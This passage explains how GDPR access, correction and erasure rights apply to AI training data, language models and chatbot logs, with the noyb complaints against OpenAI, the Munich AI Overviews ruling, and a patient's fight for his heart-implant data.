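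Article 11 of the GDPR allows a controller to decline a request if it can show that it cannot identify the person's data, unless the person supplies further details. The article also does not require controllers to keep or acquire extra information just to answer requests. The CNIL expects developers to rely on it often for training data. For example, a developer that has blurred the faces in a set of photographs does not have to keep the originals in case someone asks for their picture.

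Developers can turn this into a privacy argument against searching at all. To find Ines, the company would need her name and old usernames, and would have to connect them. It would then learn that the translator and kestrel77 are the same person and that she has epilepsy.

The argument is strong against indexing everyone in the dataset in advance, and the CNIL warns that people's rights cannot justify overly intrusive methods. The argument is much weaker when Ines asks for the search herself, because she chooses which details to supply and the developer can delete them after the search. The CNIL also says that a developer relying on its legitimate interests may need to offer people safeguards, such as a right to object without giving reasons, and that the developer may then process the data needed to identify them.

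Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues at Karlstad University in Sweden warn in their survey *Models in the dark* (2026) that a broad reading of what counts as being unable to identify people could become a "dangerous loophole". They describe Article 11 as prohibiting the collection of extra information for identification, but its wording only frees the controller from having to collect it. A developer that is willing to search can therefore hardly cite Article 11 as a reason to refuse.

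If the developer finds Ines's posts, the CNIL recommends giving her the passages themselves, with any labels and other information attached to them. If the developer finds nothing, it can truthfully say that nothing matched the details she gave, but it usually cannot say that she was not in the data, because a forum member may have quoted her without naming her.

### The model's weights

The model's weights, or parameters, contain no entry for Ines. Training adjusts them much as it did in Marta's attendance software, except that the language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A fact that appears in many places leads to many small adjustments in the same direction. The Swiss law firm VISCHER, in *The right of access to large language models* (2024), gives the example of Donald Trump's date of birth, which a model can learn because it appears so often in the training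 text.

Memorisation means that a model has stored training text closely enough for someone to extract it. Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, generated large amounts of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorised. They confirmed that 604 came from the training data, including some with people's names and contact details. Some passages came from a single document, though the text was often repeated within it. A model can therefore memorise something about a person who is not famous, but it is more likely to memorise text that is repeated.

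Nobody can read facts about a person directly from the weights of a large model. VISCHER compares the weights to the pixels in a picture of a page of text, where a sentence is visible in the whole picture but no single pixel carries its meaning. The CNIL accepts that developers generally cannot identify the weights that correspond to one person, but mentions exceptions such as support vector machines, an older type of model that keeps some of its training examples unchanged.

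The developer can still test the model from outside by asking "Who is Ines …?" with her full name, or by entering the first half of a forum post and checking whether the model completes it word for word. An exact continuation of a long and unusual passage is strong evidence of memorisation. A fluent biography is weaker evidence, because language models also invent facts about people. A failure to produce anything about her proves little, since another prompt might have worked. Graßhoff and colleagues point out that the results depend on how the tester words the prompts, and that an attack on the model can expose other people's data. A search for Ines might bring up the medical history of someone who shares her name.

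#### Membership tests and their errors

A membership test asks whether a particular text was in the training data, even if the model does not reproduce it. The tester gives the model the text and records how probable the model finds each token, given the ones before it. The usual measure is the average loss:

loss = −(1/n) × (log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ pₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens and p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gives them. If the model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the loss is 2 bits, and at one sixteenth it is 4 bits. Training lowers the loss on the training text, so an unusually low loss suggests that the text was in the training data.

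Suppose Ines's forum post has a loss of 3.1 bits, while similar posts from after the crawl average 3.4. The model may have trained on her post, or she may write more predictably than other people. Duan and colleagues (2024, *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*) tried several tests for whether a text was in the training data, using models with up to 12 billion parameters whose training data are public. In most settings the tests barely beat random guessing. They attribute this partly to training sets so large that the models see each text only a few times, and partly to the overlap between texts inside and outside those sets.

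An invented test that is somewhat better than guessing shows what this means for people who ask. It flags 10 percent of the texts that were in the training data and 5 percent of those that were not. If 1,000 people each submit a text, and half of the texts were in the data, the results are:

| | In the training data | Not in the training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 50 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 450 | 475 |

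A third of the flagged texts were never in the training data. Of the 925 texts that the test did not flag, 450 were in it, so a negative result only lowers the chance that Ines's text was in the data from 50 percent to 49 percent.

Developers can get clearer results by planting random strings, called canaries, in the training data and later checking whether the model leaks them. But they have to plant the canaries before training, and the results show the model's general tendency to leak, not whether it has memorised anything about Ines.

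#### How much a model could hold

A developer might instead tell Ines that the model is far too small to contain its training data. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much models can store by training them on random strings of bits. These strings have no patterns, so a model can predict them only by storing them. They estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter.

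A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text would be roughly the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity would be 1.44 trillion bits, or 180 gigabytes. The training text would take up 60 terabytes at about four characters per token, so the model could store 0.3 percent of it. Even if the text could be compressed to a sixth of its size, the share would be under 2 percent.

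The estimate shows that a model cannot contain a copy of all its training data. It is almost no evidence about whether the model contains a fact about Ines, because a fact about one person takes up very little space. Identifying one of eight billion people takes 33 bits, and identifying one day in a century takes about 15 bits. At 48 bits each, the dates of birth of everyone alive would fill just over a quarter of the model's capacity.

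No real model would use its capacity that way, since it also has to store grammar, general knowledge and other things it needs for prediction. Applying the 3.6 bits to a larger model is also an extrapolation, because the models in the experiments had at most 1.5 billion parameters. But the calculation shows that, for an access request, it matters whether this particular post was unusual or repeated enough for the model to store it, not how much the model can store per token on average.

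### Does the model contain personal data?

If a model contains no personal data, Ines has no right of access to it, however good the tests become. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that language models contain no personal data. It reasoned that a model breaks text into fragments and stores only abstract relationships between them, which do not relate to any individual. On this view, people can ask about a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not about the model itself. Denmark's authority had taken a similar position a year earlier.

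OpenAI gives people much the same answer. It has explained on its help pages that a model does not store copies of the text it learns from, and that training only changes the numbers in the model slightly. According to VISCHER, the company had by mid-2024 apparently refused to say anything about the content of its models, probably because it did not regard that content as personal data. The help-page explanation is accurate, but it does not answer Ines's second question, because a model that stores no copy of a page can still give someone's date of birth.

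In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, the EDPB rejected a general answer to whether models contain personal data. As quoted by Graßhoff and colleagues, it found that personal data may remain "'absorbed' in the parameters of the model" even if nobody designed the model to provide them. Under its test, a model is anonymous only if the risk of someone extracting personal data directly from it and the risk of its answers revealing such data, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. The assessment takes into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

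VISCHER also rejects the Hamburg view, but thinks the answer depends on who is using the model. A company that runs a general chatbot on a model may be using personal data in it, but a company that uses the same model to sort machine parts is not. The Court of Justice's 2025 judgment in *EDPS v SRB* gives this relative approach some support, because the court accepted that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. The EDPB took the judgment into account in new guidelines on anonymisation, according to the Maltese regulator's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (IDPC, 2026).

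| Position | Does the model contain personal data? | What Ines could learn about the model itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hamburg and Denmark | No | Nothing |
| EDPB | Yes, unless the risk of drawing data out is insignificant | Her data, so far as the developer can find them |
| CNIL | In some cases | The results of the developer's tests, or a statement that it cannot rule out memorisation |
| VISCHER | Depends on the user and the use | Answers produced the way the controller normally uses the model |

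The extraction experiments are hard to reconcile with the Hamburg view. If a prompt can extract a person's telephone number, it makes little difference to that person that the model stores it as fragments. The EDPB's test fits the evidence better, but it is difficult to apply to one person because the developer runs the extraction tests, and they miss a great deal.

The CNIL's solution is for the developer to report the tests it ran. If they show that the model memorised data about Ines, the developer must confirm this to her. If they show no memorisation but cannot rule it out, the CNIL recommends telling her that the model may have memorised data about her. For a generative model, the developer should also send examples of any answers that contain her data. This reply would be honest, but most people would get the same statement that nobody knows whether the model memorised their data.

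VISCHER suggests four ways to answer Ines's access request. The company could ask the model standard questions about her, let her write the questions, search its logs for past answers about her, or tell her which of her data were in the training set. VISCHER considers the logs closest to the purpose of the right of access, since they show what the company has really done with her data. Letting Ines write the questions gives her more control, but she may provoke statements that no ordinary user would have seen.

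### The chat logs

The logs are ordinary text, so the developer can search them like any other database. If Ines has an account, her own conversations are easy to find. Her name may also appear in other people's conversations, for example if a client asked the chatbot whether she was reliable or a colleague pasted in an e-mail from her. A name search would find many of these, but the developer would have to check which Ines each person meant and protect the privacy of whoever was typing.

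According to VISCHER, chatbot logs typically fall under the right of access. It expects people to use access requests to find out what a company's employees have told its chatbot about them. The chatbot may run on another company's model, so the request has to go to whoever keeps the logs. The model's developer may truthfully reply that it has none.

A log also shows what the system has stated about Ines, which no test of the weights can reconstruct with certainty. If the chatbot told a client that she had a criminal record, the log contains that sentence, whether or not the model would produce it again today. But the log does not show whether the model memorised the claim, invented it or took it from the client's own message. According to the CNIL, if the personal data in an answer come from the prompt and not from the model's memory, the user, not the provider, is responsible.

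Logs can also become training data if the company uses conversations to improve its next model. Ines's chats would then pass through the same filters as the web pages, and the filters might remove her account name first.

### Taking someone out of a model

Suppose the developer finds the forum posts and Ines wants them removed. She has good arguments, because she wrote the posts as a minor, which the CNIL mentions as a possible ground for objecting, and they concern her health. The EDPB's draft says that developers should delete sensitive data that accidentally ended up in a dataset as soon as they identify it, including when the person asks. The developer can delete the posts from the dataset within minutes, but the model has already been trained on them.

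The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the posts. In 2024 the CNIL wrote that developers should consider this whenever it is not disproportionate, which depends mainly on how sensitive the data are and how much harm a leak could do. It said they could collect requests and retrain periodically, using the GDPR's extended deadline of three months. Graßhoff and colleagues quote a more lenient 2026 version of the guidance, under which a controller may "in principle" reject the request because retraining costs so much. They contrast this version with Juliussen, Rui and Johansen (2023), who argue that Article 17 entitles people to full retraining because no other method has a proven guarantee.

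Machine unlearning methods aim to remove the influence of particular data with less computation than retraining the whole model. Exact methods guarantee that the model behaves as if it had never seen the data. One of them splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers, so removing Ines's posts means retraining only one of those models. Approximate methods adjust the finished model to suppress the posts' influence, and may leave traces.

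Graßhoff and colleagues list several problems with unlearning. Models tend to get worse as they unlearn more, sometimes abruptly, and there is no standard way to check that an approximate method worked. Unlearning can also expose the person it should protect, because someone with access to the model before and after the change can compare the two. Past experiments have recovered the deleted data from the difference. To correct a fact, the developer would have to unlearn the old version and then train the model on the new one.

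Output filters are the practical alternative. They block certain questions or answers without changing the weights. The EDPB's draft lists them among the safeguards for sensitive data. Privacyworld.blog objects that a filter only stops the data from showing, so it should not count as reducing the interference with people's rights. It also criticises the EDPB for relying on a 2019 judgment on search engines, because a search engine can remove a result for one person and everyone can check that it has gone, whereas a model has no equivalent. The criticism is fair about erasure. But most of the harm Ines fears would come from someone reading an answer about her seizures, and a filter that works prevents that.

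Filters and retraining help only with the copy that the developer controls. Companies adapt, combine and pass on models. Graßhoff and colleagues call these derivatives "models in the dark", because neither the person nor the original developer can trace them all. They cite Meta's figure of more than one billion downloads for its Llama models. When a controller has passed on personal data to particular recipients, the GDPR requires it to tell them about a correction or deletion, unless that is impossible or disproportionate. If the controller has made the data public, it has a comparable duty for deletions but not for corrections. So if a published model has the wrong date of birth for Ines, the developer has a weaker duty to tell others about a correction than about a deletion.

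### The Council's position on AI training

Ines is therefore better off objecting before training than after it. The EDPB concedes in its draft that personal data is hard to delete from a model once training is over. The CNIL considers it good practice for developers to leave some time between assembling a dataset and using it, and to keep a list of people who do not want their data collected from particular sites.

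Ines's right to object depends on the developer's legal ground for using her data. The EDPB thinks consent will rarely work for scraping and expects most companies to rely on their legitimate interests. They must show that they need the data and that people's interests do not outweigh their own. People's reasonable expectations count in this balance. If a forum blocks crawlers and states that it does not permit AI training, its members can't be expected to foresee that their posts will be used for it. If the patient forum did that, Ines has a strong case. In *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR*, Hengesbaugh expects regulators to ask for the company's written assessment of this balance soon after a complaint.

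In October 2026, the EU's member states adopted a negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus in the Council that would add an Article 88bis to the GDPR, stating that developers may use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests. As late as April, a compromise text had explicitly opposed such an article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

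noyb's *EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies* (2026) reads the article as making almost any use of personal data for AI lawful automatically. It adds that the safeguards in the text change nothing, because the GDPR already contains them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reads it more narrowly. The balancing test remains, because it is part of the legal ground that the article refers to, and the right to object would apply to AI whatever legal ground a company relies on. If that is correct, one safeguard would be new, since at present people cannot object in this way to uses based on a contract, for instance. But noyb's concern is understandable, because a company could cite the article as a sign that lawmakers have already decided the balance in its favour.

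Sensitive data such as Ines's posts would come under a narrower exception. The training data could include them only incidentally, and a company that found them would have to delete them. If deletion was technically impossible, the company would have to keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The Council would thus accept filters instead of erasure in such cases, a solution that privacyworld.blog criticised in the EDPB's draft.

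Another part of the text, a new Article 25a, could affect access requests more directly. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council rejected the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data. But Cornelißen points out that, under Article 25a, pseudonymised data are not personal data for a recipient that cannot identify the people behind them. A developer that bought the forum's archive with usernames replaced by codes might tell Ines that it holds no personal data about her. Her offer to supply her old username would not help unless the seller also disclosed which code replaced it.

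Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two institutions will then negotiate the final text with the Commission.

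## ChatGPT's false statements about real people

Chatbots also generate statements about people that appear in no training text, known to researchers as hallucinations. If Ines asked the developer where such a statement came from, the developer might have no page to show her. noyb, the privacy organisation that supported the complaint against the Austrian credit bureau KSV1870, has brought two complaints against OpenAI over false statements by ChatGPT. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) now handles both and had not decided either by autumn 2026.

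### A wrong date of birth

noyb filed the first complaint with the Austrian data protection authority in April 2024, on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the person concerned. ChatGPT had given a wrong date of birth for him, and he had asked OpenAI to stop this. By noyb's account, OpenAI replied that it was impossible. noyb also complained that the company had not disclosed which data had led ChatGPT to the date or where they came from.

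The Austrian authority tried to broker a settlement in May 2024, according to the log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. In June OpenAI answered Schrems's access request, but noyb still considered the answer incomplete. In September the authority concluded it could not decide the case alone, and in January 2025 the DPC passed the complaint to one of its complaint-handling units. noyb's case list, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed the complaint as pending after two years and five months.

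The case went to Ireland because of the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule. When a company uses personal data across several EU countries, the data protection authority in the country of its main EU establishment takes the lead. OpenAI's main EU establishment is in Dublin.

The DPC has already closed a similar complaint without ruling on it. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) concerns someone who asked OpenAI in June 2023 for all the personal data it had used to train any model. OpenAI gave a fuller answer 16 months later, after the DPC had stepped in. It explained that it does not index its training data by person. It can search for a specific identifier, such as an e-mail address, but this will not find every mention of someone. It had not found the complainant's e-mail address, and it promised to filter their verified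 personal data out of future training runs. The complainant did not reply to the DPC's last message, so the DPC treated the complaint as withdrawn. The DPC never decided whether the search was good enough, and the search could not have shown what ChatGPT tells users about the complainant.

### An invented murder

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer described a man from Trondheim who was serving 21 years in prison for murdering two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and trying to kill the third. Holmen has never faced a criminal charge. But he is from Trondheim and has three sons, and noyb (2025) noted that the age gap in the story was close to the real one. BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* and other outlets reported that he told reporters he was most scared that someone could read the answer and believe it.

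Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a standard reply. In March 2025 noyb filed a complaint for him with the Norwegian data protection authority. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the false answer and fine-tune the model (train it further) so that it gives accurate results about him. It also asked for a temporary restriction on the use of his data and suggested a fine. Holmen's complaint is only about accuracy, while Schrems had also complained about access.

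noyb named OpenAI's American company as the respondent to keep the case in Norway. It argued that the Dublin office employed mostly sales staff who had no say over the model, and suspected OpenAI of opening it to benefit from the Irish authority's "protection by inaction". The argument failed, and by the end of June 2025 the DPC was the lead authority. noyb's case page listed the complaint as pending in November 2026 and showed no later step.

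### The Italian fine

On 30 March 2023, before either complaint, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily restricted OpenAI's use of data about people in Italy, partly because some of ChatGPT's information about people was wrong. According to *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2024), the Garante suspended the restriction in April on several conditions. One was that OpenAI give people, including non-users, an online tool for correcting inaccurate data about them in ChatGPT's answers. If correction was technically impossible, OpenAI had to delete the data.

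OpenAI set up a form for objections and deletion requests. On correction, it told the Garante that it was still researching the matter and that people could use the form or send an e-mail. In November 2023 it added that it corrected errors where possible, for example by fine-tuning, and otherwise kept the personal information out of ChatGPT's answers altogether. OpenAI told Schrems that it could not correct his date of birth, so withholding information may be the main remedy it can offer.

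In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. The infringements it listed were:

- failing to notify the Garante of a data breach
- failing to show that it had identified a legal ground for training before it began
- shortcomings in its privacy policy
- having no system to check users' ages
- not carrying out an information campaign that the Garante had ordered earlier.

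Accuracy was not among them, although it had been one of the reasons for the original restriction. The Garante had sent Ireland its files on infringements it regarded as continuing, and these may have included the inaccurate answers.

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision because the Garante should have handed over the whole case, which was still open when OpenAI's Irish company became its recognised EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that were complete by then. The judge replied that an authority's competence cannot depend on the nature of the infringement, because deciding that would mean examining the merits first. She did not examine the other grounds of appeal, so no court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI must offer a way to correct false answers.

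The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali has removed the decision from its website, "temporarily" according to its notice. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) considers the outcome a defeat on the merits in practice. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts only one European fine in this field, which no longer stands.

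### Why a false answer is hard to inspect

A language model has no entry for Schrems that OpenAI could correct. A chatbot generates its answer when a user asks, normally picking each token partly at random from the model's probabilities. If the model gives March a probability of 40 percent and October 35 percent as his birth month, some users will read March and others October.

This also makes a rare error hard to find. If the murder story appeared in 2 percent of the answers to Holmen's question, an investigator who asked 20 times would have a 67 percent chance (0.98²⁰) of never seeing it. The investigator would need to ask about 150 times to reduce that chance to 5 percent.

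A model may also be out of use by the time a report on it appears. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which the investigators tested until May 2024. The report appeared two years later, after OpenAI had released GPT-5.5. OpenAI also added web search to ChatGPT after Holmen asked his question. When Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* repeated the question, ChatGPT mentioned several people called Arve Holmen with links to Norwegian businesses and said it did not know whether they were the same person.

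ChatGPT may have produced the story because it chooses each word to fit the ones before it. People mostly ask "Who is …?" about someone with a public profile, which could explain why the answer said that Holmen "gained attention due to a tragic event". The text then had to continue with a tragedy, and the training data contained many murder reports. But The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* points out that the origin is unclear, and this explanation does not account for the correct details. Those might have come from a web page, from other information that ChatGPT had about Holmen, or partly from chance, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities.

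An access request could help to decide between these possibilities, because OpenAI can search its logs and Holmen's account. However, OpenAI cannot provide a source for the murders if none exists. The origin of Schrems's wrong birth date is less clear, because ChatGPT may have learned it from a page with a mistake or may have guessed. If ChatGPT gives the same wrong date nearly every time the question is repeated, it probably learned the date somewhere, whereas a guess is more likely to change from one answer to the next.

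The conversation is a record of the false answer Holmen received from ChatGPT, and it was still available under a permanent link when noyb complained. OpenAI could delete it in seconds, but this would not make the model less likely to produce the story again.

### What each remedy changes

OpenAI could use at least five remedies, and they affect the two errors differently.

| Remedy | Effect on the model | Schrems's wrong date of birth | Holmen's murder story |
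| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking the name | None | Gone, along with everything else about a public figure | Gone if the user types the name in the expected form |
| Filtering answers | None | Works only if the filter contains the right date | Works if the filter recognises accusations of serious crime |
| Adding web search | None, but the model has pages to draw on | Usually corrected, if the pages are right | Less likely, but the model may confuse people |
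| Fine-tuning | Adjusts the parameters | Less likely | Less likely |
| Retraining | Produces new parameters | Corrected only if the date came from pages that the developer removes | No particular page to remove if the model invented it |

Blocking and filtering only hide the error, as with Ines's forum posts. A block affects everyone who shares the name and may fail if someone asks about "the father from Trondheim" instead. OpenAI told the Garante that it had also trained its GPT models to refuse questions about private or sensitive information, except about public figures. This safeguard depends on the model recognising who is private, and the false answer presented Holmen as someone whose case the media had covered widely.

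Web search is the only one of the five that lets a person inspect anything, because the answer can link to its sources. But the model still writes the answer and can combine two people's pages into one biography. It may also answer from its parameters when a search finds nothing or does not run.

Fine-tuning comes closest to correction. A developer trains the model on many versions of the question paired with the right answer. In Holmen's case, the right answer would be that the model has no reliable information about him. This training makes the old answer less likely, but a different wording could still bring it back, and the model's answers about other people can change too. The developer also needs to keep the correct data, so Schrems would have to let OpenAI use his real date of birth to get rid of the false one.

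noyb also argues that the false information about Holmen may still exist in the training data, as Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* reported. If the model invented the story, it was never there. noyb's concern is better directed at the parameters, which might still produce the story when web search is off.

### Is an invented statement personal data?

noyb's complaints assume that a false answer about a person is that person's personal data. The law supports this. The right to rectification would make little sense if false information fell outside the definition of personal data, and Austria's Supreme Administrative Court treats even an inaccurate score as personal data. ChatGPT's answer contained Holmen's full name, home town and three sons, so it identified him, and anyone who believed it would treat him as a murderer.

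However, a company can argue that a language model does not record or assert anything about Holmen and only generates likely text, as a novelist might accidentally give a character his name. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, argues that this depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. By that test, a murder story that uses Holmen's name is not his personal data if the user asked for fiction, but the same text is his personal data if the user asked who he is.

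The test works well for these two requests, but it is harder to apply once the text leaves the chat, because someone who receives a screenshot of the story without the request cannot tell that it was fiction. It is also uncertain whether a company could make all its answers "appear fictional" by attaching a warning.

In Canada, OpenAI also argued that privacy laws do not apply to answers that users generate for personal and domestic purposes, but the regulators found that they had jurisdiction. The GDPR has a similar exemption for household activities, but according to its preamble, the exemption does not cover companies that provide the means for those activities.

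### When is it a breach?

If the statement is personal data, Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR applies. It requires personal data to be accurate and the controller to take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay, taking into account the purposes for which it uses them. noyb argues that the false answer breached this principle. But the phrase "every reasonable step" suggests that a single error is not automatically a breach, and that the authority must consider what the company could have done.

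OpenAI's best reply is that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, as in Peter Nowak's exam case. If ChatGPT exists to generate plausible text, a wrong sentence does not defeat that purpose. This argument is plausible for poems and draft letters, but weak when someone asks who a person is, and weaker still once OpenAI adds web search to help ChatGPT answer factual questions.

noyb's case is strongest on what happened after Holmen wrote to OpenAI. A company can hardly foresee every false story about every person, but from then on it knew about this one, and it sent him a template. OpenAI could answer that the web search it added has since made the story less likely. The DPC would then have to decide whether a general improvement is a reasonable step for one person, or whether Holmen can insist on a measure aimed at his name.

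### The disclaimer

OpenAI warns users that answers may not accurately reflect real people, places or facts. The warning may reduce harm by making readers more careful. According to noyb, it is also an admission that the company cannot comply with the accuracy principle. That goes too far, since OpenAI can admit to occasional errors without admitting that it has failed to take reasonable steps against them.

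In a May 2024 report, a taskforce of European regulators welcomed such warnings as a safeguard against misunderstanding but found them "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). According to CPO Magazine, this is because users are likely to take the answers as fact despite the warnings. The report does not bind Ireland's DPC, but the DPC is a member of the board that set up the taskforce.

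A German court has dealt with a similar defence under different law. In January 2026, a Google search for a Munich publisher together with the German word for "scam", which autocomplete had suggested, produced an AI Overview, the summary Google places with its search results. The overview said that the publisher was known for dubious practices and lured customers into subscriptions. It had confused the publisher with other companies. The first source it listed, a law firm's article, did not mention the publisher.

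The publisher and a sister company asked Google to remove the text on 2 February. Eight days later, a search still produced a similar text. On 28 May 2026 the LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, granted most of the injunction they requested. It barred Google from repeating eight of the claims about the publisher and seven about its sister company as they appeared in the January overviews. Google risks a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each breach.

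Google argued that it only displayed other people's information and, like an ordinary search engine, was liable only after being notified of an obvious violation. The judges disagreed. They considered the overview Google's own statement because it reworded and organised the results and added claims that none of the linked pages contained. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, finds the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual.

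The judges also pointed out that the publishers could not sue the websites, which had never made the accusations. If Google were liable only for obvious violations, nobody would be responsible for a false statement that takes some checking to disprove. They thought Google could do this checking, because it can compare an overview with its source pages. A chatbot that answers from its parameters alone has no such pages, so the argument does not fully apply to Holmen's case.

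Google also argued that sensible users know they must check AI answers and can do so through the links. The court held that a speaker is liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it by further research, just as a newspaper is liable for a false headline that the article inside corrects. It added that the overview would lose much of its advertised benefit if users had to check every link. The overview's text contained no warning that it might be unreliable, so the court did not have to decide whether a prominent warning would have helped Google.

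Google told the court that the text had since disappeared through machine learning updates, and later overviews warned users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious companies. Google said in a statement added to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) that overviews are designed to "reflect" what is already on the web. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that the company was set to appeal.

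The Munich order requires a result, whereas the GDPR's accuracy principle requires reasonable steps, so German personality rights may offer better protection against a false answer. But the judges left the GDPR aside only because the publishers who sued were companies, and they noted that it takes precedence over national law in principle. A German court hearing a case like Holmen's would therefore first have to decide how far the GDPR allows it to apply the national rules on which the publishers won.

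## Heart implants: patients who could not see their own recordings

Hugo Campos, a patient in California, could not read what the defibrillator in his chest recorded about his heart, although its manufacturer could. An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) like his delivers an electric shock within seconds when its software classifies a heart rhythm as life-threatening, and nobody reviews the decision first.

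Engineers wrote the rules in ICDs like the one Campos received, so the software did not learn them from data. But he was in much the same position as someone scored by a trained model, because he wanted to know what the device had recorded and what it had inferred from the recording.

### How an ICD decides to deliver a shock

A wire inside the heart picks up the electrical signal of each beat, and the ICD measures the time between beats. An interval of 500 milliseconds means the heart is beating 60,000 / 500 = 120 times a minute.

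Lena, an invented patient, has a simplified ICD with a single rule. If at least 18 of the last 24 intervals between her heartbeats are shorter than 320 milliseconds (faster than about 188 beats a minute), the device classifies her rhythm as ventricular fibrillation and shocks her. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart's main pumping chambers quiver instead of pumping, and only a prompt shock is likely to save the patient.

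The rule measures only speed, so a fast but less dangerous rhythm can also trigger a shock. One day Lena climbs the stairs during an episode of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers that is rarely an immediate danger. Her pulse races, 19 of the 24 intervals fall below 320 milliseconds, and the device gives her a painful, unnecessary shock. If her cardiologist had set the limit at 300 milliseconds, perhaps only 12 intervals would have counted and the device would not have shocked her.

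Real ICDs make further checks, such as comparing the timing of the upper and lower chambers or the shape of each beat. For some fast rhythms they first try a short burst of rapid pacing, which hurts much less than a shock. Even so, in MADIT II, a large American trial of ICDs, 83 of the 719 patients with a device received at least one inappropriate shock.

The settings strongly affect the error rate. MADIT-RIT, a trial published in 2012, randomly assigned 1,500 patients to conventional settings, treatment only for rhythms of at least 200 beats a minute, or a longer wait before treatment. Both alternatives reduced the risk of a first inappropriate treatment by more than three quarters over an average of 1.4 years. Fewer patients died with the 200-beat threshold than with conventional settings.

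An ICD monitors every heartbeat, but its memory is small, so it stores the electrical signal mainly for short periods around events that its software has flagged. If Lena faints and the software flags nothing, there may be no recording of that moment. The device also tracks its battery life, the time it takes to deliver a shock, and changes in electrical resistance in the chest that can indicate fluid build-up, according to MIT Technology Review's *Getting Health Data from Inside Your Body* (2011).

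The device therefore produces both recordings and inferences. The stored signal is a recording. The label "ventricular fibrillation" and an alert for the clinic to review the episode are inferences from it.

### From the bedroom to the manufacturer

In an essay for Slate (2015), Campos described how his ICD sent its data wirelessly to a monitor in his bedroom, usually while he slept. The monitor passed the data over a telephone line to the manufacturer's data warehouse. Doctors could log in at any time to see reports on their patients. The four largest manufacturers selling in the United States, Medtronic, Boston Scientific, St. Jude Medical and Biotronik, all offered such remote monitoring, and none gave patients access to the data.

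Manufacturers usually sent doctors and hospitals only summaries and made them sign contracts restricting their use of the raw data, according to IEEE Spectrum's account of a Wall Street Journal report. A doctor who wanted to help a patient might therefore have had no further data to share, or no permission to share it.

A clinic can also read an ICD directly with a programmer, a machine that communicates with the implant and can change its settings. Doctors call this an interrogation. Patients could normally get no more than the printed report.

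### What Campos asked for and what he got

Campos has hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle that can cause sudden cardiac arrest. He collapsed while rushing for a train, and in November 2007 doctors implanted a Medtronic ICD. In 2008 he started asking Medtronic for the device's raw data to find out what set off his frequent abnormal rhythms. He told the radio programme On the Media that he wanted all the data, not only the clinically relevant part that his doctor saw.

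The first Medtronic employee Campos reached did not understand the request and referred him to his doctor, a company spokesman told MedCity News (*Patient's demand for his device data leads Medtronic to uncharted territory*). Campos gave talks and interviews, and in early 2012 Medtronic invited him to its headquarters in Minnesota. He saw no result for more than a year.

In June 2013 Medtronic's chief executive, Omar Ishrak, tweeted a fitness app's screenshot of his morning run. Campos replied that Ishrak was not giving patients the same access to their devices. Ishrak promised to have his staff work with Campos, and on 5 July a nurse at Stanford's hospital gave Campos an XML file, a structured text format that software can process. According to MD+DI's *How One Tweet from Medtronic CEO Omar Ishrak Changed A Patient's World*, Medtronic had written a script for the database where the clinic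 kept its patients' rhythm data, which exported the file whenever Campos sent a remote transmission.

A Medtronic spokeswoman called the timing of the tweet a coincidence. She said Campos had long been able to receive the same data in the same format as his doctor, and that the company had now supplied the data in the format he preferred. Campos replied that an interrogation report was not the raw data he had asked for.

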